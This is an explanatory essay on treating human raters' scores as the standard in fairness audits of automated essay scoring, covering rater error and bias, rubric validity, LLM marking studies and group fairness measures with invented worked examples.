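# Human raters as the standard for judging whether automated scores are fair

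## How human scores are used to check automated scores for fairness

Automated scoring uses computer programs to mark answers that have no single correct form, such as essays, short written explanations and recorded speech. It is used in large examinations such as the GRE, for admission to graduate school, and the TOEFL, a test of English for speakers of other languages. To check whether a program treats different groups of test takers fairly, testing organisations usually compare its scores with human raters' scores for the same answers, separately for each group. The result depends on the assumption that the human scores are right, or nearly right.

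Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020), in *Digital Module 18*, a short course for specialists in educational measurement, describe automated scoring as mimicking human scoring and say it has spread because it is faster and cheaper. Typically, trained raters score some of the answers against a rubric (a written description of what each score level requires), and a program built on those scores marks the rest. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), the in-house guidance of the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), divides the program's work into two steps. One algorithm measures features of the answer, and another turns those measurements into a score. For an essay, the features might include grammatical accuracy and the sophistication of the vocabulary, though some programs only record whether certain strings of letters or words occur.

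In the guidance's invented example, about 10,000 people a month take an admissions test and write two essays each, which receive scores from 1 to 5. A scoring program multiplies each of ten essay features by a weight and adds up the results to get the automated score, M. Its developers choose the weights that bring M closest to a human rating of the same essay. The human score, H, is one rater's score for the essay or the average of a few raters' scores. Every essay gets at least one human rating, and the writing score averages the human and automated scores.

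Human scores are used both to train automated scoring programs and to evaluate them. ETS notes that scoring programs almost always learn to predict a human rating. Evaluators then treat human scores as correct when they judge the finished program. People in the field often call these reference scores the "gold standard", which suggests that they contain no error. *Validation of automated scoring*, a Michigan State University study of middle-school science answers, describes human scores as having historically filled both roles, and they still do. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), the system was both trained on and judged against ratings from 1 to 5 by trained raters, and by that standard it did about as well as the raters.

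Human scores can be used to check an automated scorer even when they weren't used to train it. Large language models, the general-purpose text programs behind chatbots, can mark an essay from a rubric and instructions without first learning from a set of scored essays. Researchers still judge these models' marks by how well they match human ones. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) synthesizes research on this match, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that it depends on the model, the prompt and the institution.

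Fairness is a question for evaluation, so human scores affect it most when they serve as the reference for judging automated scores. Their use in training also matters. ETS warns that a program trained to predict human ratings will reproduce any biases the raters have, and if raters with the same biases then supply the reference scores, both sets of scores will be biased in the same way.

### What counts as a fair score

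Educational testing defines fairness in terms of the construct, the skill or knowledge that a test is meant to measure. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) consider a test fair when differences in scores come only from differences in skills that belong to the construct. People whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage on a test of English, but Madnani and colleagues accept it because it is relevant to understanding English. Knowledge of a reading passage's subject is not part of the construct, so they suggest comparing test takers from different fields of study to see whether it has affected the scores.

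The profession's main rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025) traces how the rulebook changed. The 1999 edition found little consensus on what fairness was and left it mostly outside the test developer's job. The 2014 edition, which a joint committee is now revising, made fairness a foundation of testing alongside validity and reliability. It says a fair test measures the same construct in everyone, produces scores that mean the same thing for everyone, and neither helps nor hinders people because of personal characteristics irrelevant to the construct. A mathematics test so wordy that it becomes a reading test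 is unfair to pupils still learning English on all three counts.

In a fairness check, a group is any set of test takers who share a characteristic that is irrelevant to what the test measures but might affect their scores. Familiar examples are gender, race, disability and first language. ETS holds that no single list suits every test, and mentions country, test centre and type of instruction as other possibilities.

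None of this requires groups to have the same average score. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a reply to critics who wanted the University of California to stop using admissions tests, attributes the gaps to unequal schooling and compares blaming the test to blaming a thermometer for global warming. It also cites the 2014 *Standards*, under which a gap between groups is a reason to look harder for bias but does not by itself establish bias. That principle is sound, but the thermometer comparison holds only if the thermometer is accurate, and an auditor has to find out whether the scorer is. Average scores alone cannot settle this, because either unequal schooling or a biased scorer could produce a gap of half a point.

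### Why the reference is a human score

A fairness audit checks whether a scoring system treats defined groups differently for reasons unrelated to the construct, so it needs some estimate of what each group should have scored. The ideal reference would be the deserved score (D), the score a response merits under the construct regardless of what any rater would give it, but nobody can observe that score. Because evaluators of both human and automated scores have no direct access to the true underlying differences between groups, as Yaneva and von Davier point out in *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, they use a stand-in.

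Testing bodies had decent reasons for choosing human scores as the standard. Responses to open-ended tasks, such as essays, are seldom simply right or wrong, so someone has to judge them, and test makers write the tasks and rubrics with that judge in mind. A skill like writing is arguably close to the ability to produce work that competent readers think is good. The scoring program is built to predict human judgements, so comparing its scores with them is the natural way to see if it works. ETS calls closeness to human ratings by far the most important evidence that automated scores relate to the construct being measured, and acknowledges that it is often the only evidence anyone provides.

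ETS also concludes that the case for automated scores can often be no stronger than the case for the human scores. In its guidance, it therefore asks for evidence of the quality of the human ratings before anyone uses them to build a scoring program, including evidence that this quality is consistent across important groups of test takers.

### A small audit

In this invented example, an auditor has 1,000 essays from each of two groups, A and B, on a writing test scored from 1 to 5. Every essay has a human score and an automated score. In both groups, the scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.8 points.

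| Group | Average human score | Average automated score | Automated minus human | The same gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.60 | 3.64 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| B | 3.20 | 3.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

The human raters score group B 0.40 points below group A, which the auditor accepts as a real difference in writing skill. The program scores group B 0.60 points below group A, and the auditor objects to the extra 0.20. *Machines Imitating Humans*, guidance from the American education research organisation WestEd, gives 0.10 standard deviations as an example of the largest acceptable gap between automated and human averages. The gap is within that limit for group A but twice the limit for group B, so the auditor concludes that the program scores group B too harshly.

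Pooling the groups would have hidden the problem, because over all 2,000 essays the program is only 0.06 points below the raters, or about 0.08 standard deviations, which passes. This is why WestEd insists on separate figures for each group. If the automated averages had been 3.60 and 3.20, the auditor would have cleared the program despite the 0.40-point difference between the groups.

Published audits follow the same pattern with more elaborate statistics. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) tests whether the residuals, the gaps between predicted and human scores, differ between demographic groups. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French tests, reports no bias by language, gender or task in its core set of essays, where the raters agreed strongly with one another. The software that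 Madnani and colleagues built for such checks normally compares automated scores with human scores, but it lets the user name a different gold standard. Auditors choose to use human scores as the standard, since the same calculations would work with another one.

### The argument behind the verdict

Getting from the table to "the program scores group B too harshly" takes more than subtraction. Written out, the argument has four premises:

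1. The human score measures the construct.
2. The fairness measure reads a gap between automated and human scores correctly, so that a gap in one group means unfair treatment by the program and no gap means none.
3. Random error in the human scores is small, or the auditor has corrected for it.
4. Human error does not depend on group.

A verdict of "fair" needs the premises just as much as a verdict of "unfair" does. A line of algebra shows where they enter. For any essay,

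M − H = (M − D) − (H − D).

The auditor wants to know M − D, the program's score minus the deserved score, but can observe only M − H, the program's score minus the human raters' score. In group B, M − H averages −0.16, and that figure alone can't show whether the program is too harsh. If the raters gave group B the scores it deserved, the program is 0.16 points too harsh on average. If the raters were themselves 0.16 too harsh, the program is 0.32 too harsh. If the raters were 0.16 too lenient, the program is correct on average and the difference comes from the raters' error.

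The difference between a human score and the deserved score, H − D, is made up of random error and rater bias. Imagine that a very large number of raters of the same kind scored one essay. Their average is the human true score (T). Random error is the difference between a single rater's score and T, and it comes from mood, tiredness and which rater happened to get the essay. It largely cancels out in an average over 1,000 essays, but it does more harm in measures that compare test takers who received the same human score, so the argument needs a premise about it. Rater bias is the difference between T and D. Raters of the same kind share this bias, so adding more of them would not reduce it.

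Whether human scores measure the construct depends partly on the rubric. ETS points out that even raters who apply a rubric faithfully cannot give meaningful ratings if it fails to identify the right elements of a performance.

The premise about the fairness measure can fail even when the raters are perfect. A program could score group B's best essays too low and its weakest too high, and the errors could cancel to give an average gap of zero. A program can also agree closely with human raters for the wrong reasons. Madnani and colleagues observe that proficient writers tend to write more, so a program that mostly rewards length will track human scores reasonably well while being unfair to anyone who writes well and briefly. ETS illustrates the general point with reading and mathematics scores, which often correlate highly even though the two are different skills.

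The last premise requires only that the raters as a whole are no stricter with one group than with the other. They can make errors, and they can even be too strict with everyone, because that shifts the gap between the program's scores and theirs by the same amount in both groups and so doesn't change the comparison between groups.

Bias shared by human raters is also hard to detect from inside the scoring process. ETS explains that when a testing programme assigns raters to essays at random, the difference between two raters' scores can be related to test takers' characteristics only by chance, whereas the difference between a program's score and a rater's can be related to them systematically. So the −0.16 in group B is good evidence that the program and the raters differ systematically on that group, but it does not show which is wrong. ETS holds that good training can remove raters' biases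 and asks testing programmes to watch for their return. The most familiar way to do this is to have a second person score a sample of the essays and see how often the two raters agree. But ETS acknowledges in a footnote that an error common to all raters causes no disagreement between them, so this check would not reveal a bias if every rater marked group B down by the same amount.

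## What a human score measures and what scrutiny of raters can show

The audit argument rests on the premise that the human score measures the construct. Whether it does depends on what people mean by the right score, which could be one rater's score (H), the human true score (T) or the deserved score (D). Testing organisations work mostly on bringing H close to T, but an audit requires H to be close to D, or at least equally far from D in every group.

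### Agreement and correctness

Suppose an essay deserves a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters on this test share a dislike of informal phrasing, which has nothing to do with the construct, and a very large panel of them would average 3.4 for the essay. The rater who happens to receive it gives it a 3. The error then has two parts:

H − D = (H − T) + (T − D) = (3 − 3.4) + (3.4 − 4) = −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0

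Adding raters shrinks only the first part. If individual scores for this essay typically fall 0.6 points from their average of 3.4, the mean of four raters will typically fall about 0.3 points from 3.4, and the mean of a hundred raters about 0.06 points. A hundred raters therefore give a very precise estimate of T, but T is still 0.6 points too low.

If every rater disliked informal phrasing enough to give the essay a 3, T would be 3 and any statistic of rater agreement would reach its maximum, but the essay would still score one point lower than it deserves.

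T also depends on the pool of raters. Schoolteachers marking their own district's essays and temporary staff at a scoring company may give the same essay different average scores, and each average is the human true score for that pool. An auditor who calls human scores the standard has chosen one of these pools, often without saying so.

D may not exist at all for an essay. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, notes that a one-word answer can have an objectively correct mark, while an extended essay may have a range of legitimate ones. Exam boards can take the most senior examiner's mark as the "definitive mark", but Williamson thinks it more appropriate to say that other markers agree with that examiner than that they are accurate. The paper also cites research describing English examiners as awarding marks based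 on their values, including their knowledge of the discipline, without a full theory of an underlying ability. On the most extreme reading of this view, the deserved score is whatever the community of examiners would give. D would then equal T, and a bias shared by all examiners would be impossible by definition.

That reading goes too far. Ofqual's rules require examiners to apply the criteria consistently whoever the student is. If every examiner marked down essays with foreign-sounding names at the top, they would all be breaking that rule, and they would all be wrong. D may be vague enough that both a 3 and a 4 are defensible for some essays, but it can still rule out some scores.

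### What each check on raters can find

Most of the work of supervising raters goes into the rubric and into comparing a rater's scores with someone else's. This comparison can expose an error only if the other person doesn't make the same one.

Clear rubric wording removes much of the disagreement among raters. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), a post from the Center for Assessment, describes a rubric that originally required a thorough and accurate explanation with at least two details that clearly supported the argument for a score of 3. The test's developers changed this to the required concept and two supporting details, and changes of this type improved rater agreement by up to 30%. NCIEA reports that the scores remained as valid as before, but higher agreement doesn't establish this, because raters would also agree more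 if the rubric told them to count words. Subject experts have to compare the rubric with the construct to find out whether it rewards the right things. Their review can identify missing or irrelevant criteria, but not how raters will use the rubric.

Raters then train on answers that content experts have already scored. In ETS's account, the training leader asks the raters for their scores on each answer, then discusses the experts' score and the reasons for it. Each rater must then pass a test on a new set of pre-scored answers. Palermo's *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes such a test in an American programme that scored short answers from 0 to 2. Raters had to match the experts exactly on 70% of the answers in at least one of two sets of ten, and they failed a set if any of their scores in it differed from the experts' by two points.

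A qualifying test catches people who have misunderstood the rubric, but ten answers is a small sample. Leaving aside the rule about two-point errors, a rater who would match the experts only 60% of the time in the long run has about a 62% chance of passing at least one of the two sets. The test also can't reveal the experts' own errors. If they undervalue a certain kind of answer, the training teaches new raters to undervalue it too, and a rater who gives such an answer the score it deserves will lose marks on the test.

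Check papers continue this comparison after scoring begins. The scoring company mixes answers with known expert scores into raters' ordinary work without telling them which they are. In Palermo's programme, check papers made up 5% of the answers scored. They can identify careless raters and raters whose standards drift over the weeks, and they can show that the whole pool has moved away from the experts, which a comparison between two raters could miss. If they include enough answers from each group of test takers, and someone breaks the results down by group, they can also show that raters are harsher than the experts towards one group. But they only compare raters with experts, so they can't detect a bias that raters and experts share.

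In double scoring, a second rater independently scores some of the answers, usually 10–20%. Comparing the two sets of scores picks up random error and raters who are unusually strict or lenient. NCIEA warns that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy. Pressure to agree can also distort the scores. For example, on a scale from 0 to 2, a rater who gives every doubtful answer a 1 will never differ from another rater by two points on those answers. *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, a note on judging essays, sports and other performances, lists pressure to conform among the causes of tainted ratings and says that a ban on disagreement turns judges into interchangeable "scoring machines".

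When two raters disagree, a third rater or a supervisor may decide the score, which is known as adjudication. This can correct one rater's mistake, but if both raters make the same mistake, they agree and no adjudication happens. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, also objects to adjudicating only the small share of answers that happen to get two scores. Suppose two answers are of similar quality. One is double-scored, receives a 0 and a 1, and goes to a supervisor, who settles on 1. The other gets a 0 from a single rater and keeps it. Palermo recommends either double-scoring every answer and resolving every disagreement, or using the double-scored sample only to measure consistency and separately rescoring answers that raters probably got wrong. If a programme adjudicates only a sample, auditors who use its scores have a reference of mixed quality.

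Back-scoring means rescoring answers that already have a score. Supervisors may reread a particular rater's work, which can catch errors that the supervisor would not have made. A programme may also have this year's raters rescore a sample from an earlier year to see whether standards have shifted, and then adjust the new scores. NCIEA notes that this adjustment is meant only to make the two sets of scores comparable, so it typically doesn't matter whether it makes the scoring better or worse. If last year's raters were too hard on one group, the adjustment can carry that harshness into this year's results.

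These checks are therefore better at finding random error than shared bias. Williamson cites an argument that the public cares more about partiality than random error, because exams are partly meant to replace bribery and nepotism as ways of handing out opportunities, and partiality defeats that purpose in a way that random error does not.

### What predicts a working rater's accuracy

Palermo's 2022 study shows how well a closely supervised pool of raters can do by these methods. Palermo works for Measurement Incorporated, an American test-scoring company, and used monitoring data from English tests that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in spring 2017. The study covered short research and writing answers scored from 0 to 2, not full essays. It compared 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 check papers with the experts' scores for the same papers,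 and measured accuracy as the absolute difference between the two.

The average gap was 0.15 points, roughly what would result if raters were one point off on every seventh answer. Palermo then used a statistical model to separate the sources of variation in accuracy. Differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of it, differences between test questions for another 3%, and differences between teams of raters for less than 1%. Differences between answers accounted for 22%. The remaining 71% was unexplained, and would include passing lapses and the way a particular rater reacted to a particular answer.

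Performance on the qualifying test predicted accuracy on the job, but only slightly. Raters who qualified despite being two points away from the experts on some answer had an average gap 0.02 points larger than that of comparable colleagues, about an eighth of the overall average gap. Raters on the evening shift were less accurate by 0.012 points. Scoring experience, level of education, being a current teacher and working from home made no detectable difference. Programmes therefore offer auditors weak evidence of the quality of their human scores when they point to raters' experience and advanced degrees.

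Raters' scores differed from the experts' by about 0.04 points more on writing answers than on research answers. Palermo suggests this is partly because each research question had its own rubric, while the writing questions shared general ones. Answers from grades 3 to 5 were also somewhat harder to score than those from grades 6 to 8, perhaps because younger children's answers were more idiosyncratic and fitted the rubrics and sample answers less well. Answers from any group of students whose writing looks unlike the samples might also be harder to score, but the study didn't compare demographic groups.

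Palermo takes the small differences between raters as a sign that training, qualifying and monitoring were probably working. That seems right as a judgment about whether these raters applied the experts' standard. The results are much weaker evidence that the scores measure the construct, for two reasons.

First, the study treats the experts' scores as the true ones. Some of the 22% that depends on the answer could come from answers on which most raters disagreed with the experts in the same direction, and it's impossible to tell from the data who was right. Second, the study ignores the direction of the gaps, so a rater who is always too harsh looks the same as one who is always too lenient.

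Monitoring data could show more than this. The raters scored an average of about 485 check papers each, which is plenty for comparing their scores with the experts' group by group, provided that the check papers include enough answers from each group and that someone records whether each rater scored above or below the experts.

### An essay in African American English

African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, "she working" can mean that she is working now, while "she be working" means that she works regularly. Suppose a student writes an essay for a state writing test arguing that school should start later in the day. The argument is clear and well organised, and several sentences follow the grammar of African American English. The rubric gives a single overall score from 1 to 5 and reserves the top two scores for essays with good control of standard English.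 Trained raters give the essay a 3. They would have given it a 4 if the grammar had been standard English and everything else had stayed the same.

One explanation is that the raters are biased. The rubric's notes may tell them to count grammar against an essay only when it obscures the meaning, which it doesn't here, and they may have marked it down anyway. They may also have judged the argument to be weaker because of the grammar. Separate scores for argument and grammar would help to show this. If correcting only the grammar raises the argument score, the raters are letting grammar affect their judgment of the argument. Researchers can test this in an experiment, and a later section describes experiments on rater bias. Check papers could also reveal the problem, as long as they include essays like this one and the experts who scored them followed the notes.

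The raters may instead have followed the rubric correctly. If the test is meant to measure how well students build an argument, a rubric that reserves the top scores for standard English makes the scores depend partly on something irrelevant. The raters would still pass their qualifying test, agree with one another and match the expert scores on the check papers, because the experts used the same rubric. Retraining the raters would not help, and fixing the problem would require rewriting the rubric and rescoring the essays.

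The 3 could also be correct. Many American schools teach the conventions of standard English, and a test's designers may state openly that it measures them. In that case the student hasn't shown one of the skills being tested, and if students who speak African American English score lower on average, the gap may reflect what their schools taught. People who defend this view say that colleges and employers expect standard English, so hiding the gap would not help the students. Critics reply that the test's designers chose which variety of English would count, and that a single overall score makes a student who argues well look like one who argues badly. Both points have some force, and reporting grammar separately from argument would answer much of the second.

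Even if standard English is part of the construct, raters may penalize departures from it too heavily, for example by taking off a full point where the rubric justifies half a point.

Suppose one scoring program gives the essay a 3 and another gives it a 4, and an auditor compares both with the human score of 3. A single essay isn't enough to judge the programs, so suppose also that the same pattern holds across a large group of similar essays.

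| Why the human score is 3 | Deserved score | Program that gives 3 | Program that gives 4 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters go beyond the rubric | 4 | One point too low, but passes the audit | Correct, but looks too generous | Retrain the raters and rescore |
| The rubric departs from the construct | 4 | One point too low, but passes the audit | Correct, but looks too generous | Rewrite the rubric and rescore |
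| The construct includes standard English | 3 | Correct, and passes the audit | One point too high, and looks too generous | None needed for the human scores |

The human and automated scores are the same in every row, so the auditor can't work out which row applies by comparing them more carefully. An experiment with edited essays can show whether the raters are departing from the rubric. To decide whether the rubric departs from the construct, the auditor needs a clear statement of what the test measures and how people will use the scores, preferably one that the testing body wrote before anyone saw the results. Some tests don't have one. Williamson cites research that found the constructs behind England's curriculum-based exams were sometimes "very weakly described", and in such cases an auditor may have no way to say whether a 3 or a 4 is right.

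The rule that a student's identity must not affect the mark doesn't settle the question either, because the raters in this example never saw the student's name or race, only the writing, and the writing does differ between the two versions of the essay.

### What a marking machine is for

Whether agreement with human marks counts in a program's favour depends on what the program is supposed to do. Williamson's Ofqual paper, published on 14 January 2026, separates four possible aims, which it takes from work that David Williamson, a researcher at ETS, published in 2013:

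- **Predict** the mark that a human would have given, by whatever means.
- **Complement** human markers, by capturing some parts of the construct better than they do and other parts less well.
- **Replicate** human marking, including its flaws.
- **Improve** on human marking, by keeping what is good in it and removing what is not.

Agreement with human marks alone supports only the claim that a program predicts those marks. To claim that the program replicates human marking, a developer also needs evidence about how it arrives at its marks, since the program may be rewarding something irrelevant, such as length. To claim that it complements human markers, the developer needs evidence about which parts of the construct the program covers and which the humans cover. Williamson reports that testing organisations usually cite this last aim when they combine human and automated scores, relying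 on humans to cover the full construct and on the program for consistency.

A program meant to improve on human raters has to disagree with them when they make mistakes. In the first two rows of the table, a program built to predict human marks should give the essay a 3, and one built to improve on them should give it a 4. The better the second program corrects the raters' mistakes, the worse it does in an audit that treats the human score as correct. A developer who wants to show improvement therefore needs outside evidence about D, such as judgments from a panel that has examined the disputed essays closely or a separate measure of the same skill.

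Williamson concludes that agreement with human marks alone is not enough to establish validity. Williamson cites Bennett and Zhang, who accept that automated scores could be interchangeable with human ones if the case for the human scores were perfect and the two sets agreed almost perfectly. They think the case for human scores is unlikely to be perfect in practice, so they reject human ratings as the sole standard and possibly even as the main one. The working paper sets out Ofqual's thinking and is not a new rule. Existing regulations prevent exam boards from using AI as the only marker, though Ofqual is interested in using it to check human marking.

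*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence to collect for scores from human raters, programs with hand-built features, programs with general language features, and generative AI models that mark from a prompt. The evidence falls under the five types that the *Standards* recognise (such as test content and relations with other measures), plus fairness.

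Their checks on human scoring cover whether the rubric matches the construct, how good the human ratings used to train a program are, and how well raters agree with each other within each subgroup of test takers. For the essay in African American English, the rubric check could expose a mismatch with the construct. The subgroup check could show that raters are less consistent on essays like this one, which would itself be a warning to an auditor, but it would not reveal a penalty that all the raters impose equally.

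Casabianca and colleagues also ask for more evidence when a generative model does the marking, including proof that its scores are reproducible and an expert evaluation of the reasoning it writes out. Because nobody can inspect such a model to see which features of an essay it uses, they say evaluators must rely heavily on the relationship between its scores and human ratings. Evaluators therefore depend most on human scores for the kind of program people understand least, which makes the quality of those scores more important. Williamson also reports that in their worked example, which used GPT-4 on a writing test, the evidence was too weak to support reporting its scores unless the testing programme combined them with human ratings or with scores from e-rater, ETS's older essay-scoring program.

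### Agreement that doesn't travel

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* illustrates how poor a guide an agreement figure from one setting is to agreement in another. The researchers took 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham that staff had already marked for students' degrees. Three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) marked them without training on local examples. The researchers tried 27 prompts, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they gave the usual distribution of marks, and what steps they set out for the model to follow. They then chose the best prompt for each model.

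They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best results were 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at every university, and no prompt was best for every model. Giving the models the university's full rubric improved none of them and made Gemini's marks clearly worse. Some universities award more marks in the middle of the scale, where the models do best, but this explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest came from less accurate marking of work within the same grade bands.

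The models also made similar mistakes. They bunched marks towards the middle, so that assignments ten marks apart in the human marking were only about 2.5 to 3 marks apart in theirs. On average, they gave 11.6 marks too many to work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, against an expected 19% if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human markers least. Averaging the models' marks did not remove these errors, just as a larger panel of raters does not remove a bias they all share.

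Sentence complexity and readability helped predict the models' marks but had no detectable relation to the human ones, and the researchers point out that such surface features vary with students' language background and schooling. A model could therefore agree moderately well with human markers overall and still lower some groups' marks for reasons unrelated to attainment. The study didn't compare groups of students, so it doesn't show that this happened.

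These errors are all measured against the human marks, and the universities may not have marked to the same standard. The researchers list marking conventions as one possible reason agreement varied between universities. If conventions differ, each university has its own T, and a model could look worse at one university because of how staff there mark. The data can't show whether this happened, because each assignment had only one final mark. To judge how well human markers agree with each other, the researchers relied on earlier studies of psychology marking, in which correlations between pairs of markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

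## Fairness measures that treat the human score as correct

Suppose the raters got everything right, so that the human score H equals the deserved score D for every response. The difference between the program's score M and H is then entirely the program's error. Auditors still have to judge from thousands of these errors whether the program is fair to different groups, and the usual methods can lead them to call a program unfair when it treats everyone alike, or fair when it doesn't.

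### Four measures

Auditors most often use the standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap in standard deviations (SD) on which the small audit in the first section relied. For a group g,

SMD(g) = (average M in g − average H in g) ÷ SD

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, note that the SD can be that of the human ratings or a pooled figure for both sets of scores. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, use a different version. They first convert each set of scores to z-scores, which state how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the average for all test takers, and then average the difference within each group:

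SMD(g) = average over g of [z-score of M − z-score of H]

Loukina and colleagues at ETS argue that the SMD mixes several kinds of fairness, and they define three other measures to separate them. Each uses a linear regression to find R², the share of the variation in the program's errors that group membership accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

- Overall score accuracy (OSA) is the R² from predicting the squared error, (M − H)², from group. It is high if the program makes bigger mistakes on some groups than on others, in either direction.
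- Overall score difference (OSD) is the R² from predicting the plain error, M − H, from group. It is high if the program tends to be too generous to some groups or too harsh on others.
- Conditional score difference (CSD) is the R² from predicting M − H from both group and human score, minus the R² from human score alone. It is high if people with the same human score get different automated scores depending on their group.

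An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Groups A and B each write 100 essays. The raters give group A 20 twos, 30 threes and 50 fours, and group B 50 twos, 30 threes and 20 fours. The average human score is 3.3 for group A and 2.7 for group B, and the standard deviation of all 200 human scores is 0.84.

Two programs score the essays. The first pulls scores towards the middle, so every essay that deserves a 2 gets 2.3, every 3 gets 3.0 and every 4 gets 3.7. The second gives 3.3 to everyone in group A and 2.7 to everyone in group B, regardless of what they wrote.

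| | Compressing program | Group-average program |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, group A / group B | −0.09 / +0.09 | 0 / 0 |
| SMD, group A / group B | −0.11 / +0.11 | 0 / 0 |
| Average squared error, group A / group B | 0.063 / 0.063 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Advantage of A over B at the same human score | 0 | +0.60 |

The compressing program gives essays with the same human score the same score in both groups, but its SMD is beyond 0.10 for each group. Group A loses on average only because it has more essays with a human score of four, and the program scores all of those 0.3 points too low. The group-average program is grossly unfair, because it gives an excellent essay 3.3 if the writer is in group A and 2.7 if the writer is in group B. Yet its SMD and average errors are zero and its squared errors are equal across groups, so only the conditional comparison shows the unfairness.

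Computing the SMD from z-scores reverses the result for both programs. The conversion stretches the compressed scores back to the spread of the human ones, which removes the first program's error and brings its SMD to zero. It also turns the second program's two values into gaps of +0.64 for group A and −0.64 for group B. Two auditors who both report "the SMD" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same program. Their figures agree if the testing organisation has already rescaled the automated scores to the mean and standard deviation of the human ones, which Casabianca and colleagues describe as a popular method.

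### Where the customary limits come from

Most auditors take their limits from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. (The first author is the ETS researcher whose four aims for automated marking appear in Ofqual's working paper.) Four of their limits are in wide use:

| Statistic | Customary limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between program and rater (quadratic weighted kappa or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
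| Drop in agreement compared with two human raters | Less than 0.10 |
| SMD for all test takers together | No more than 0.15 |
| SMD for any one group | No more than 0.10 |

The threshold of 0.70 for correlation is based on the fact that, at that level, the program accounts for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). The other three thresholds are rules of thumb. It makes sense that the limit on the standardized mean difference (SMD) is tighter for groups than overall, because only a shift that differs between groups distorts the comparison between them. But an SMD of 0.11 is not much more harmful than one of 0.09. On a four-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.74, an SMD of 0.10 amounts to about one response in fourteen being scored a point too high, or the same share a point too low.

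Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scores complement human ones. If the reported score is the average of the two, it differs from the human score by only half the gap between them. Researchers now apply the same limits to programs that would score alone, where the reported score differs by the whole gap. The statistics have also become standard in school testing. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa and the SMD as its evaluation metrics.

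### Four scorers whose fairness was known in advance

To find out what affects the measures, Loukina and colleagues built scorers designed to behave in known ways. They used 26,710 recorded answers from 4,452 people who had taken a large test of spoken English, with 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Each person answered six questions, speaking for 45 seconds or a minute on each, and human raters scored each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers used three quarters of the answers to fit the scorers and tested them on the other 6,768.

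All four scorers were linear regressions that predicted the human score, but they had different information to work with:

- The random scorer had only a random number.
- The perfect scorer had the human score plus a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.
- The almost perfect scorer had the human score plus more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
- The metadata scorer had only the speaker's home country and the country where they took the test.

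The first three scorers had no information about native language beyond what the human score contains. The metadata scorer's information was almost entirely about native language, since country and language largely go together in this sample. A good fairness measure should therefore single it out.

| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | SMD, German speakers | SMD, Japanese speakers | OSA | OSD | CSD |
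|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.78 | +0.63 | 0.020 | 0.189 | none |
| Perfect | 0.97 | −0.02 | +0.02 | none | 0.012 | none |
| Almost perfect | 0.83 | −0.13 | +0.11 | 0.003 | 0.058 | none |
| Metadata | 0.44 | +0.93 | −0.70 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |

("None" means that the effect of native language was not statistically significant.)

The almost perfect scorer exceeded the 0.10 SMD limit for two languages. An auditor relying on the SMD would conclude that it was too harsh on German speakers and too generous to Japanese speakers, although the scorer could not distinguish between the two groups.

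The two groups differ in how well they speak English. German speakers had an average human score of 3.35, and 41% of their answers got the top score. Japanese speakers averaged 2.29, and 63% of their answers got a 1 or a 2. The almost perfect scorer was less accurate at the ends of the scale, because a regression on noisy information predicts scores closer to the average. In z-score terms, it overscored answers with a human score of 1 by an average of 0.35 and 2s by 0.17, and underscored 3s by 0.05 and 4s by 0.29. Weighting these errors by each group's share of answers at each score gives about −0.14 for German speakers and about +0.10 for Japanese speakers, which match the SMDs in the table apart from rounding.

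A short formula gives nearly the same figures. Let d be the distance between a group's average human score and the overall average, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the program's scores and the human ones. If the program's errors have nothing to do with group once the human score is fixed, the group's average z-score from the program is about r × d, while its average human z-score is d. Therefore

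SMD(g) ≈ r × d − d = −(1 − r) × d

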